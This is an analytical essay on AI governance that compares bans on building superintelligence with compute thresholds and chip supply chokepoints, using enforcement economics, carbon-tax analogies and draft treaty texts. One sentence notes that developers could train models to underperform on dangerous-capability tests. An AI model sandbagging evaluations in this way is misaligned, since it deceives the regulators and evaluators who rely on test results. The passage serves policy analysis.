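# How many actors an AI prohibition must regulate: supply chokepoints compared with capability bans

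## Input rules, capability bans and who each one binds

A government that wants to stop people from building a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) can ban the result or regulate the inputs needed to produce it. For example, one law might forbid anyone to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at every kind of mental work. Another might not mention superintelligence but require a permit for any training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) above a stated size. The two laws may have the same purpose, but they apply to very different people.

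A capability ban forbids creating a system with certain abilities, whoever the builder is and whatever means they use. An input rule restricts something a builder needs, such as specialised chips, rented computing time or the amount of computation used in training. A legislature can pass both, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines them in one draft treaty. Input rules are attractive because few firms control the inputs, but their weakness is that the inputs themselves are not what people fear.

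### Bound, supervised and capable populations

The number of actors a law regulates can mean the size of any of three populations, which are easy to confuse. The bound population is everyone who has a legal duty under the law. The supervised population is everyone an authority licenses, inspects or receives reports from. The capable population is everyone with the means to do what the law forbids, whether or not an authority supervises them.

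In an invented country of 50 million people and firms, five cloud companies own every computer large enough for an oversized training run, and twelve AI developers rent from them. The example assumes for now that building a superintelligence takes a run of that size, so only these 17 firms could do it. The ban on superintelligence still binds all 50 million, but it provides no supervision because a bare prohibition comes with no inspectors. The permit law requires the developers to apply for permits and the cloud companies to report large jobs, so it binds only the 17 firms, and an agency supervises all of them. This is the best case for an input rule, because the law covers everyone who could build a superintelligence and no one else.

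Suppose someone publishes a training method that needs a hundredth of the computation, and 3,000 university departments and small firms own enough chips to use it.

| Law | Bound | Supervised | Capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence, before the new method | 50 million | 0 | 17 |
| Permit law, before the new method | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Ban on superintelligence, after it | 50 million | 0 | 3,017 |
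| Permit law, after it | 17 | 17 | 3,017 |

If one of the 3,000 newcomers builds a superintelligence, it breaks the ban, but officials will have had no reason to look at that newcomer beforehand. It does not break the permit law, because its run is below the size stated in that law.

The table leaves out two complications. First, a drafter could word the permit law as "no person shall train above this size without a permit", which formally binds all 50 million. Nearly all of them would have no means of breaching it, so a law that binds a large population need not create much work for the enforcer. The second complication concerns the last column. The capable population that matters is the group able to build a superintelligence, because the legislature passed the law to prevent one. Strictly, though, the permit law forbids only unlicensed training runs, which only 17 firms could carry out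 even after the discovery.

### Training, running and the units of compute

Whether the three numbers are close in practice depends on how developers make AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly as computers process an enormous quantity of data. Running the finished model is called inference.

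Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, distinguishes this total from FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs each second. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty or prohibition applies. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". A 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

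Chip speed is usually measured against the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia that performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one chip would need about 100 billion seconds, or roughly 3,200 years, to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips would need about four months and a hundred thousand would need twelve days, though real clusters take longer because they run below full speed. The time required is most of the reason that frontier training, the training of the most capable models of the day, has needed thousands of chips.

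An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100 chip, and it lets a regulator add up hardware of different makes. For example, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, compares chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues define the unit by 16-bit speed. The two methods can give different totals for the same building, so a legal limit in H100-equivalents has to name the precision.

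At the start of 2026 the world's stock of AI chips exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A thousandth of that is 15,000, which is enough for a run of 10^26 operations within half a year, even at half speed, provided the owners can link the chips together. An authority could thus keep track of 99.9 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and still miss a frontier-sized run. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, makes the same point in general terms: what undermines a restriction is the absolute quantity of untracked chips, however small their share. (Barnett, like Scher, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers argue for an international halt.)

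Inference takes far less hardware than training. Each request passes through the finished weights without changing them, so one copy of a model needs little more than enough memory to hold it and a suitable processor. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, or about 240 years on a single chip. The finished model fits into one H100, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page for developers. Barnett puts the number of chips at 10,000 or 100,000 for training a frontier model and "only a few" for running one.

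Inference takes up most of the world's AI computing only because millions of people run copies at once. Someone who wants a single copy for a harmful purpose needs far less computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that rules on the use of models cannot prevent the gravest harms without rules on development. People can run a copy on a few chips without anyone noticing, and thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model. Some uses also do far more damage than their scale suggests, and the standard example is designing a pathogen. Barnett adds that a state that deletes a dangerous model cannot prove to its rivals that it deleted every copy. The weights of the largest published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

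All this pushes regulators towards training, the stage at which the builder still needs a great deal of hardware.

### From the lithography machine to the user

The hardware reaches the builder through a long sequence of firms, with few at each of the early stages. The sequence begins with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet light, took decades to develop, and comes from one company, ASML in the Netherlands. Chip factories, above all those of TSMC in Taiwan, use the machines to make processors designed by Nvidia and a few other companies, including Google and Amazon. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package and supplies data fast enough to keep them busy.

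After that the chain widens. Data-centre operators install the chips in buildings with enough electricity and cooling to run them. Cloud companies, often the same firms, rent out the machines. Developers train models, often on rented machines. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, mostly use capacity owned by companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Users are at the end of the chain, and most reach a model over the internet. If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the trained parameters, users with suitable hardware can run it without a cloud company.

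A legislature can attach an input rule to any of these stages. A stage is a chokepoint if it has so few providers that controlling them controls everyone who depends on them. Regulating a stage further up the chain means supervising fewer firms, but those firms are further from the act that the law is meant to prevent. A maker of lithography machines can report where it delivered them but does not know what anyone will train on the resulting chips. A cloud company at least knows who rented ten thousand of those chips for three months.

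Timing is also a problem, because controls on factories affect only new chips, not those already in use. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is much easier than tracking existing ones, and expects widespread dispersal of existing chips to be close to irreversible.

### Four properties of compute

The standard version of the argument that a government can govern AI through a few holders of hardware comes from a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, who credit Tim Hwang with pointing to the importance of compute in 2018. Several of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, a company that such rules would regulate. Four of the 19, including Heim and Anderljung, describe suspicion about this as healthy in their summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*.

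Sastry and colleagues first claim that compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, which requires permits, power lines and a very large building. They concede that an owner could put the building underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing.

Compute is also excludable, meaning its holder can keep others from using it by refusing a customer or shutting off the chip. A chip busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. Data and algorithms are not excludable once published. In the 1970s, the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

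Third, compute is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed and memory, whereas nobody has a good unit for a research team's talent. But the count measures effort, which is only a rough guide to ability. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than any human can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the figure Heim and colleagues give for GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

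The fourth property is the concentrated industry. It strengthens the other three, since a regulator can ask a few sellers where the chips went.

Sastry and colleagues grade compute "high" on all four properties, but they grade trained models "low" on detectability and quantifiability. The grades are their own judgement and aren't based on measurement. They matter for capability bans because trained models are what those bans forbid. An inspector enforcing one must find something that fits on a portable drive and then establish what it can do.

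The paper prescribes no prohibition and recommends leaving small-scale computing alone, mainly to protect privacy and avoid needless burdens. Heim adds that because the cost of a training run rises in proportion to its operations, a well-placed threshold covers the richest developers and spares start-ups and academics. He treats crossing it as a trigger for closer scrutiny rather than a ban. The supervised population is therefore small by design, but this also raises doubts. Computing power, data and algorithms all drive AI progress, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) objects that controlling compute alone lets progress continue through the other two. As algorithms become more efficient, training a model to a given ability takes less compute, so more people can afford it.

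Heim and colleagues offer a partial reply: as long as larger runs keep producing better models, the best model at any time will come from a small number of well-equipped developers, whom a government can supervise. That is enough if the danger lies in having the most capable system in the world, but not if it begins at a fixed level of ability, because each fall in the cost of reaching that level adds people who can reach it. A prohibition on superintelligence concerns a fixed level, so the evidence has to show whether, and for how many years, an authority that supervises only a few suppliers and developers can still reach everyone capable of building it.

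## Theory: when it costs less to regulate a few suppliers

A state can threaten to punish the people who commit a harmful act, or it can put duties on someone they depend on. Legal scholars and economists studied this choice for fraud and pollution long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) called the second approach gatekeeper liability, in which the law penalises private parties who could have disrupted the misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, a company that sells shares to the public needs an auditor, so an auditor who refuses to sign false accounts can stop a fraud that the police know nothing about. In AI, chip makers and cloud companies are the obvious candidates for the auditor's role.

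### When a gatekeeper can do the job

Kraakman set four conditions for using gatekeepers, which Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) applies to the internet. First, the misconduct must be serious and impossible to deter with practicable penalties, since otherwise the state could punish the wrongdoer directly. Second, gatekeepers must lack sufficient reasons of their own to refuse wrongdoers, which is plausible for a cloud company that earns money on every chip it rents. Third, they must be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what wrongdoers want or which other sellers they could turn to. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considers the burden on innocent third parties, such as honest customers who must now explain their activities.

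AI suppliers are most likely to fail the condition that buyers have no other seller to turn to. In the invented country of the previous section, the five cloud companies fully met that condition at first, because the twelve developers had nowhere else to rent. A university department that already owns enough chips doesn't need a supplier, so no supplier can stop it by refusing service.

Kraakman distinguishes three jobs that a gatekeeper can do. A whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities, a bouncer turns away customers who fail a simple test, and a chaperone watches a client closely over a long relationship. A chip maker could act as a bouncer by refusing buyers on a government list. A cloud company could act as a whistleblower by reporting any customer who rents ten thousand chips for three months. Chaperoning that customer would mean understanding the training run, which costs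 far more and requires access to trade secrets.

The law can also discourage gatekeepers from monitoring their users. Zittrain recounts two American cases about defamatory posts on early online services. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe leniently because the court wrongly believed the company could not screen what its users uploaded. In 1995 another court held Prodigy, which did screen, to the stricter standard of a publisher, and acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. A rule that held cloud companies liable only for dangerous runs they knew about would likewise reward them for not monitoring. Holding them liable for every dangerous run would push them to refuse any unusual customer. A duty to report all jobs above a stated size avoids both problems, because it does not depend on what the company suspects.

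A chokepoint can also disappear when people no longer need the supplier. Copying music or software on a large scale once took equipment and a business to pay for it, so there was a company to sue. Computer networks let strangers do the same through small favours to each other, and newer file-sharing programs ran without any central service. In 2005 the United States Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing company, but according to Zittrain the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution or use of such programs.

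### Preventing the act or punishing the harm

Kraakman's requirement that penalties fail needs a separate argument. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classifies methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, who acts and the stage at which they act. Road law has examples of each stage. The state refuses a licence to someone who cannot drive, fines a driver for speeding whether or not anyone gets hurt, and makes a driver pay for a crash. An input rule applies mostly at the licensing stage. A capability ban enforced by penalties applies after someone has built the forbidden system, ideally before it has done any harm.

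Penalties after the fact can work well for ordinary harms. If an act does $1 million of damage and the authorities catch one offender in four, a fine of $4 million makes the expected fine equal to the damage. People will then commit the act only if they gain more from it than others lose. In general, the right fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection.

The formula fails to deter when the fine exceeds what the offender owns. Suppose a superintelligence would do $1 trillion of damage and its builder had a one in ten chance of being caught. Under the formula, the fine would be $10 trillion. A company worth $5 billion can lose only $5 billion, so its expected fine is $500 million, and a project expected to earn more than that is still worth the risk to its shareholders. The threat of prison adds some deterrence, but prison terms are limited too, and they do little to deter a builder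 who believes the system will be safe. A fine also cannot repair irreversible harm, and a severe enough disaster may leave no court able to impose one.

Punishing a risky act, whether or not it causes harm, allows smaller fines that more offenders can pay. *The Scope of Punishment*, by Garoupa and Obidzinski, compares sanctions for harm with sanctions for the act that might cause it. In its simplest model, where offenders care only about the average outcome, the two deter equally well, but sanctions for the act punish more people. If 1,000 people each do something with a one in a hundred chance of causing $10 million of damage, and the authorities catch everyone, each person's expected fine is $100,000 under either rule. Fining for harm means collecting $10 million from each of about ten people, while fining for the act means collecting $100,000 from each of the 1,000, and far more people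 can pay the smaller fine.

An input rule applies even earlier. It penalises unlicensed training runs, most of which would have produced nothing dangerous, so a larger share of those it catches have harmed no one. This is tolerable when only 17 firms can carry out such a run, but it would be much harder to defend if thousands could.

### What a regulator has to measure

A capability ban is an extreme case of what lawyers call performance-based regulation, which prescribes a result and lets firms choose the means. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) argues that the case for this approach remains largely theoretical, and urges legislators to look closely at how each alternative will be enforced. The first difficulty is measurement. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) point out in *Management-Based Regulation* that even with taxes and tradable permits, which leave firms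 free to choose their methods, regulators must still measure each firm's performance to calculate the tax or check that the firm holds enough permits.

An AI model's abilities are much harder to measure than smoke. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, describes several problems. Questions from a public test may have leaked into the training data and inflated the score, and a small change in wording can shift the result. Developers could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Showing that a model lacks an ability is far harder than showing that it has one, and new abilities may appear later when users find better prompts or connect the model to other tools. The compute used in training has none of these problems. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it afterwards, partly because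 cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour.

Prohibitions also have a timing problem of their own. An official who finds dangerous levels of a pollutant can order the factory to cut them, but if a test reveals a superintelligence, the prohibition has already failed. Defenders of capability rules can answer that testing should begin well below the forbidden level, so that a regulator can stop a developer whose latest model comes close. That is a good answer for developers who submit their models, but the regulator must also know who the developers are, and a bare ban does not provide a list of them.

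### Taxing carbon at the refinery

The most fully worked-out example of regulating upstream comes from climate policy. In *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) asked where the United States should collect a tax on greenhouse gases. The country had 247 million registered motor vehicles but 146 operating refineries, so a tax on refineries would reach every driver without inspecting any vehicles. They counted almost 450,000 natural gas wells, but the 500 largest operators accounted for more than 93 per cent of production. After adding 1,438 coal mines and the points of import, they concluded that a tax collected at fewer than 3,000 places could cover 80 per cent of American emissions.

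Regulating further upstream does not always reduce the number of actors to regulate. There were 1,470 coal-fired generating units, almost the same as the number of mines, so the case for taxing mines depended on other practical advantages.

The scheme works because a given unit of fossil fuel releases the same amount of carbon wherever and whenever someone burns it, so officials can measure the fuel instead of the emissions. It also works because the refinery passes the tax on in its prices, so the economic effect is the same whoever pays it. The government can give a credit for the few exceptions, such as oil that ends up in asphalt.

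Compute, like petrol, has few suppliers, but it is less closely related to the harm. A closer comparison is with fertiliser, which makes farm soils release more nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. Metcalf and Weisbach attribute almost 4 per cent of American emissions to nitrous oxide from farm soils, and regard it as a prime example of a large source that is difficult to tax. The amount released also depends on the soil, irrigation and tillage, so a tax on fertiliser would match emissions only on average. Training compute is a similarly rough guide to what a model can do.

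The bigger difference between a tax and a prohibition is how much harm the uncovered part can do. Metcalf and Weisbach recommend widening the tax until the benefit of covering slightly more emissions equals the extra administrative cost, and they accept leaving some sources out. That is sensible for a tax, because uncovered emissions add only their own share of the damage. If a prohibition on superintelligence reached 80 per cent of those able to build one, the other 20 per cent could still cause all of the harm.

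### A model of the two costs

A small model can put these considerations together. Let a violation mean that someone builds a superintelligence, whether or not this breaks the rule in question, and let *H* be the harm it does. The yearly cost of an input rule, including the harm it fails to prevent, is then

*F* + *s* × *c* + *B* + *H* × *u* × *q*

Here *F* is the fixed cost of the agency, *s* is the number of supervised sites, *c* is the cost of supervising each site, and *B* is the burden on harmless users. The number of capable actors outside the chokepoint is *u*, and *q* is the chance that each of them will commit an undetected violation in a given year. The model assumes for now that supervision stops everyone inside the chokepoint.

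The matching expression for a capability ban, enforced by investigation and penalties, is

*G* + *N* × *k* + *H* × *N* × *r*

where *N* is the whole capable population, *k* the cost of investigating each member (including the disruption to those who turn out to be innocent) and *r* the chance that each commits a violation undetected despite the investigators and the threat of punishment. *G* is the fixed cost of the investigating force. It will probably be larger than *F*, because the permit agency starts with a list of firms and the investigators have to find out whom to investigate.

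The numbers that follow are invented. In the country with 17 capable firms, the permit agency costs $20 million a year, supervision costs $2 million per firm, and the burden on harmless users is $16 million, for a total of $70 million. The investigating force costs $300 million, plus $200,000 for each capable actor. A violation does $1 trillion of harm. An unsupervised actor has a one in a million chance of committing a violation each year, so the expected annual loss is $1 million. The ban cuts the chance to three in ten million and the expected loss to $300,000.

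| Capable actors | Outside the chokepoint | Input rule: spending and burden + expected loss ($ million) | Capability ban: spending and burden + expected loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 70 + 0 = 70 | 303.4 + 5.1 = 308.5 |
| 494 | 477 | 70 + 477 = 547 | 398.8 + 148.2 = 547 |
| 3,017 | 3,000 | 70 + 3,000 = 3,070 | 903.4 + 905.1 = 1,808.5 |

With 17 capable firms, the input rule costs less than a quarter as much as the ban. The two cost the same at 494 capable actors, and by 3,017 the ban is much cheaper. The expected loss under the input rule grows with every newcomer the agency does not see, but spending on the rule never changes, so it looks efficient in the agency's accounts.

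The reversal depends on how effective the investigators are. Each additional actor adds *H* × *q* to the cost of the input rule and *k* + *H* × *r* to the cost of the ban, so the ban can become the less expensive option as the population grows only if *H* × (*q* − *r*) is greater than *k*. In the example, investigation prevents $700,000 of expected loss per actor and costs $200,000. If penalties deterred nobody and the investigators found nobody, *r* would equal *q* and the ban would cost more at every population size. Fines that offenders cannot pay would raise *r* by weakening deterrence.

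The greater the harm, the fewer newcomers outside the chokepoint it takes for the two rules to cost the same. If the harm is $10 trillion, that number falls from 477 to about 42. People who think superintelligence would be catastrophic often favour chip controls, but on these assumptions they have the most to fear from even a small leak in those controls.

Money is a doubtful measure of a harm this large, but the probabilities can be compared without it. With 3,000 newcomers, the chance of at least one violation over twenty years is about 6 per cent under the input rule and just under 2 per cent under the ban. Both are poor results for a law meant to prevent any violation.

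A legislature can also adopt both the ban and the permit system, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does. If all 3,017 capable actors were equally likely to offend, adding the permit system to the ban would cost $70 million and save $8.5 million. But the 17 large AI developers differ from the other 3,000 actors because building more capable systems is their business. The permit system saves as much as it costs once each of these firms is about 13 times as likely to commit a violation as a newcomer.

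### Large harmless runs and small dangerous ones

An input rule is over-inclusive when it covers harmless activity, such as a huge training run for weather forecasting. Over-inclusion raises *B* in the model. With 17 capable firms, *B* could rise from $16 million to about $254 million before the ban became cheaper. The usual reply is that legislators can draft the rule narrowly. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that computation cost over $100 million. If crossing the threshold only triggers closer examination, as Heim proposes, a harmless project loses only some time.

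This reply is weaker for a prohibition than for a reporting rule. If nobody may cross the threshold, *B* includes the value of every useful model that the prohibition prevents, which could far exceed the compliance costs that governments usually estimate.

A threshold can also be under-inclusive, missing dangerous projects that fall below it. When researchers set MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. A threshold written for general-purpose models would not catch specialised tools trained with little compute. The 2023 American executive order therefore set a lower limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The European Union lets its Commission designate individual models below its threshold if their capabilities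 or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. A law aimed solely at superintelligence need not cover MegaSyn.

A compute limit can also miss general-purpose models that are improved after their main training run. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, such improvements can raise performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would, so a model trained well below the limit may perform like one above it. The article proposes a safety buffer, which means setting the threshold lower than the level that causes concern.

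If a lower threshold brought all 3,000 newcomers under supervision at the same $2 million each, the input rule would cost $6,070 million, about twice as much as leaving them unsupervised and more than three times as much as the ban. For the wider input rule to be cheaper than the ban, supervising each newcomer would have to cost less than about $580,000, including the burden on that newcomer. Small sites may well be cheaper to supervise than large ones, but the authority would then be regulating thousands of sites rather than a few suppliers.

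### Substitution

When a carbon tax makes petrol expensive, some drivers buy smaller cars or take the train. This substitution is the purpose of the tax, since burning less petrol emits less carbon. A developer who responds to a limit on training compute by finding a more efficient method also uses less of the controlled input, but this does not reduce the danger. Drug makers create the same problem when they switch to another chemical after a government restricts the usual one.

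Developers could also split a training run into parts that each stay below the limit, outsource some of the work, or use less compute for training and more for inference, letting the finished model work longer on each question. They could also rent machines in a country without the rule. Metcalf and Weisbach raised a similar concern about ships, which can refuel wherever there is no tax, and they proposed a border tax on imported fuel. Customs officers can enforce that tax by stopping a tanker, but they have no shipment to stop when a developer uses a foreign data centre.

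Supporters of thresholds reply that developers of the most advanced models cannot easily reduce compute without making their models less capable, and that regulators can watch for suspicious patterns below the limit. The first point holds for a given method at a given time, but it may not hold over the life of a rule meant to last for decades, and such a rule gives developers a reason to look for methods that need less compute. Monitoring below the limit can catch a training run that has been split up, provided the authority sees all the parts, but it requires the authority to supervise more users.

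A more modest defence of the input rule is that it gives the authority time to prepare. If there are 30 capable newcomers this year and the number doubles annually, the input rule costs less for about four years, until the number passes 477. At the higher stakes of $10 trillion, the turning point is 42 newcomers, which the same growth reaches in six months. In practice, the defence depends on how fast the number doubles and whether the authority uses the interval to build the investigating force it will need later.

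### Few firms and strong lobbies

An agency and the 17 firms it supervises can get to know each other well. Each firm has a great deal at stake and can afford lawyers and lobbyists, and 17 firms can coordinate more easily than 3,000. The agency may depend on the firms for technical knowledge and hire from the same small pool of experts. Economists call the result capture, meaning that the regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The firms may want a weaker rule, or a stricter one that keeps out new competitors.

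Climate policy offers some evidence that politics can override administrative convenience. Metcalf and Weisbach observed that none of the carbon pricing schemes then in existence collected upstream, where they thought collection would be cheapest. The schemes applied instead to power plants and large industrial users. One explanation they offer is that giving free permits to these firms may let politicians win over interests that could block the law. They also note that each addition to the tax base creates more opponents. By that reasoning, regulating a chokepoint has a political advantage because it affects few firms and so creates few opponents, though each of them is powerful.

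Regulatory capture would break the model's assumption that supervised firms never commit violations. Suppose lobbying weakens inspections enough that each of the 17 firms has a one in 100,000 chance of committing a violation each year, ten times the chance for an unsupervised newcomer. This adds $170 million to the cost of the input rule, bringing it to $240 million, which is still below the ban's $308.5 million. The comparison favors the ban because it leaves out the pressure the same firms could put on investigators and prosecutors.

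Legislators can also design a rule so that delay does not favour lobbyists. Metcalf and Weisbach suggest a tax rate that rises quickly on a fixed schedule, so that Congress has to revisit the tax if it wants a lower rate. A compute threshold could likewise fall every year unless the legislature voted to stop it. Firms that wanted a looser rule would then have to win a public vote, instead of only having to prevent one while better methods make a fixed threshold obsolete.

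## Draft prohibitions: whom their texts bind

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence have published texts ranging from a single sentence to a treaty of fifteen articles. The draft treaties ban superintelligence and also limit training compute and chips, because officials could not tell from the ban alone whom to inspect.

### An appeal and an early treaty

On 22 October 2025 a group that included the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Their one-sentence text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, would keep the prohibition in place until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong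 public support. By late July 2026 more than 71,000 people had signed the statement.

A law with the statement's wording would apply to everyone but wouldn't place anyone under supervision. Someone would also have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus. The statement's organisers wanted to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A short sentence suits that purpose because people who disagree about chip inspections can still sign it.

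In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) puts a capability ban and an input rule in the same article of a draft treaty. States that join must prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, as well as any system that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop. For systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers and users must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits.

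The cap in Miotti's treaty applies to "possession and use" as well as development, so it binds many people besides the companies that train models. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations, and the developers of many of them had published the weights. If the treaty took effect now, a student with one of these models on a hard drive would possess it unlawfully. The lower threshold of 10^21 operations covers even more people, because a single H100 can perform that many in about twelve days.

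Miotti's unit of measurement creates the opposite problem because he defines a floating-point operation as one on 32-bit numbers, while developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, the cap would exclude nearly all of that training. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is greater.

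Miotti leaves most of the supervision for later. Governments would report where their large stocks of advanced hardware are and negotiate in good faith to create an international inspection agency.

### A size limit in place of proof of intent

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues specifies who would carry out inspections and what they would look for. Article I forbids each member state to develop superintelligence "by any means" and requires it to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. A treaty directly binds only governments, so each government would have to pass laws that bind its residents. Those laws would have to cover every developer and every method, including methods not yet invented.

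Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector has no safe way to test for that. A suspected developer could also claim to be building only a translation program, which would be hard to disprove before the model existed.

The article therefore requires members to presume that any AI project that exceeds the limits in Article IV without explicit authorisation aims at superintelligence. An accuser then has to show only that the project exceeded the limits and was unauthorised, not what the model can do or what its builder wanted.

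The draft's ban binds everyone, but inspectors need to supervise only a few. Exceeding the main limit takes a large number of chips or a very long time, so inspectors can concentrate on places with many chips and ignore laptop owners.

Article XII lets members take "protective actions" against activities "aimed at" developing superintelligence. As a last resort, these actions can include sabotage and military strikes. Under the presumption, a government that secretly trained a large translation model would be treated as having that aim, even if it could prove that the model only translated. Any action against it would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

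A run over the limit is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, but a run under it is not automatically lawful, because Article I still applies.

### Three limits on training

Article IV prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, which Scher and colleagues call the Strict Threshold. This is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. Several models that were near the frontier in August 2025 used more. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model and because better algorithms will make future models of the same size more capable.

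A second limit in the draft prohibits further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations. The draft does not try to take existing models away from users, which it treats as infeasible once the weights are public. This rule is much narrower than Miotti's ban on possession, and it does not bind ordinary users.

Runs above 10^22 operations but within these limits require approval. The developer must submit the training code, the training data and an estimate of the operations needed. Inspectors from the United States and China must then be present at the site and approve the run in writing. They also check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. A Brazilian university training a medium-sized model would need signatures from two foreign governments. The coalition's technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

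*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same numerical limits as the agreement by Scher and colleagues but has a more lenient procedure. It treats 30 days without a reply from the international agency as approval, unless the agency asks for more time. If applications grow faster than the agency's staff, projects would go ahead by default under this draft but be held up under the agreement by Scher and colleagues.

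The presumption's phrase "limits described in Article IV" could mean only the two prohibitions, or it could also include the duty to get approval above 10^22 operations. On the broader reading, a laboratory that failed to report a medium-sized run would be in the same legal position as one that set out to build a superintelligence. Because 10^22 operations need surprisingly little hardware, the number of people the presumption could cover depends heavily on which reading the members adopt.

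### The sixteen-chip line

Article V requires owners to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a facility that the government has declared to the coalition. Members have 120 days to find these clusters and must update their register at least every 90 days.

Scher and colleagues derive the number 16 from the training limits. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At half that speed, which they call realistic but optimistic, 16 chips perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. They would take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to perform 10^22 operations. Reaching the prohibited level of 10^24 would take a hundred times as long, or about two years.

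The same calculation gives the times for other clusters.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 (approval needed) | Time to 10^23 (limit for old models) | Time to 10^24 (limit for new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |

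The limit on cluster size outside declared facilities works best for enforcing the main prohibition. Someone who owns the largest cluster allowed under that limit would have to run it continuously for two years to break the prohibition, which gives investigators time to find the project and makes it unattractive. The approval rule is much weaker, because the same person could pass its threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a week, unmonitored. The authors accept this because models trained with that much computation have so far seemed harmless.

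They are less informative about the middle column. An owner of 16 H100s could break the limit on further training of old models in ten weeks, and those models are already far more capable than anything the owner could train from scratch. The chips' combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes makes this awkward for the largest models, but many published models are much smaller.

The rule applies only above the capacity of 16 H100s, so it does not bind hobbyists or most individuals. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a few old games consoles would not reach that capacity. A small laboratory with two standard servers of eight H100s each is also exempt, though only just, because it has exactly 16.

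A third server in the same building would put the laboratory over the threshold. A single-rack Nvidia GB200 NVL72 system exceeds it alone, as does every supercomputer. Many university departments, hospitals and start-ups that have never tried to build a frontier model would therefore come under supervision. So would military and intelligence data centres, though Article VII allows less intrusive inspection of sensitive sites.

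The definition depends on where the chips are and how they are connected, and does not mention who owns them. On a literal reading, three companies that each keep one eight-chip server in a shared building would jointly have a covered cluster. Volunteers who link their home computers to train a model together could also have one, since chips "networked to perform workloads together" count as a single cluster even if they are far apart. These provisions make it harder to evade the rule by dividing the hardware, but they also extend supervision to people who may not know they are part of a cluster.

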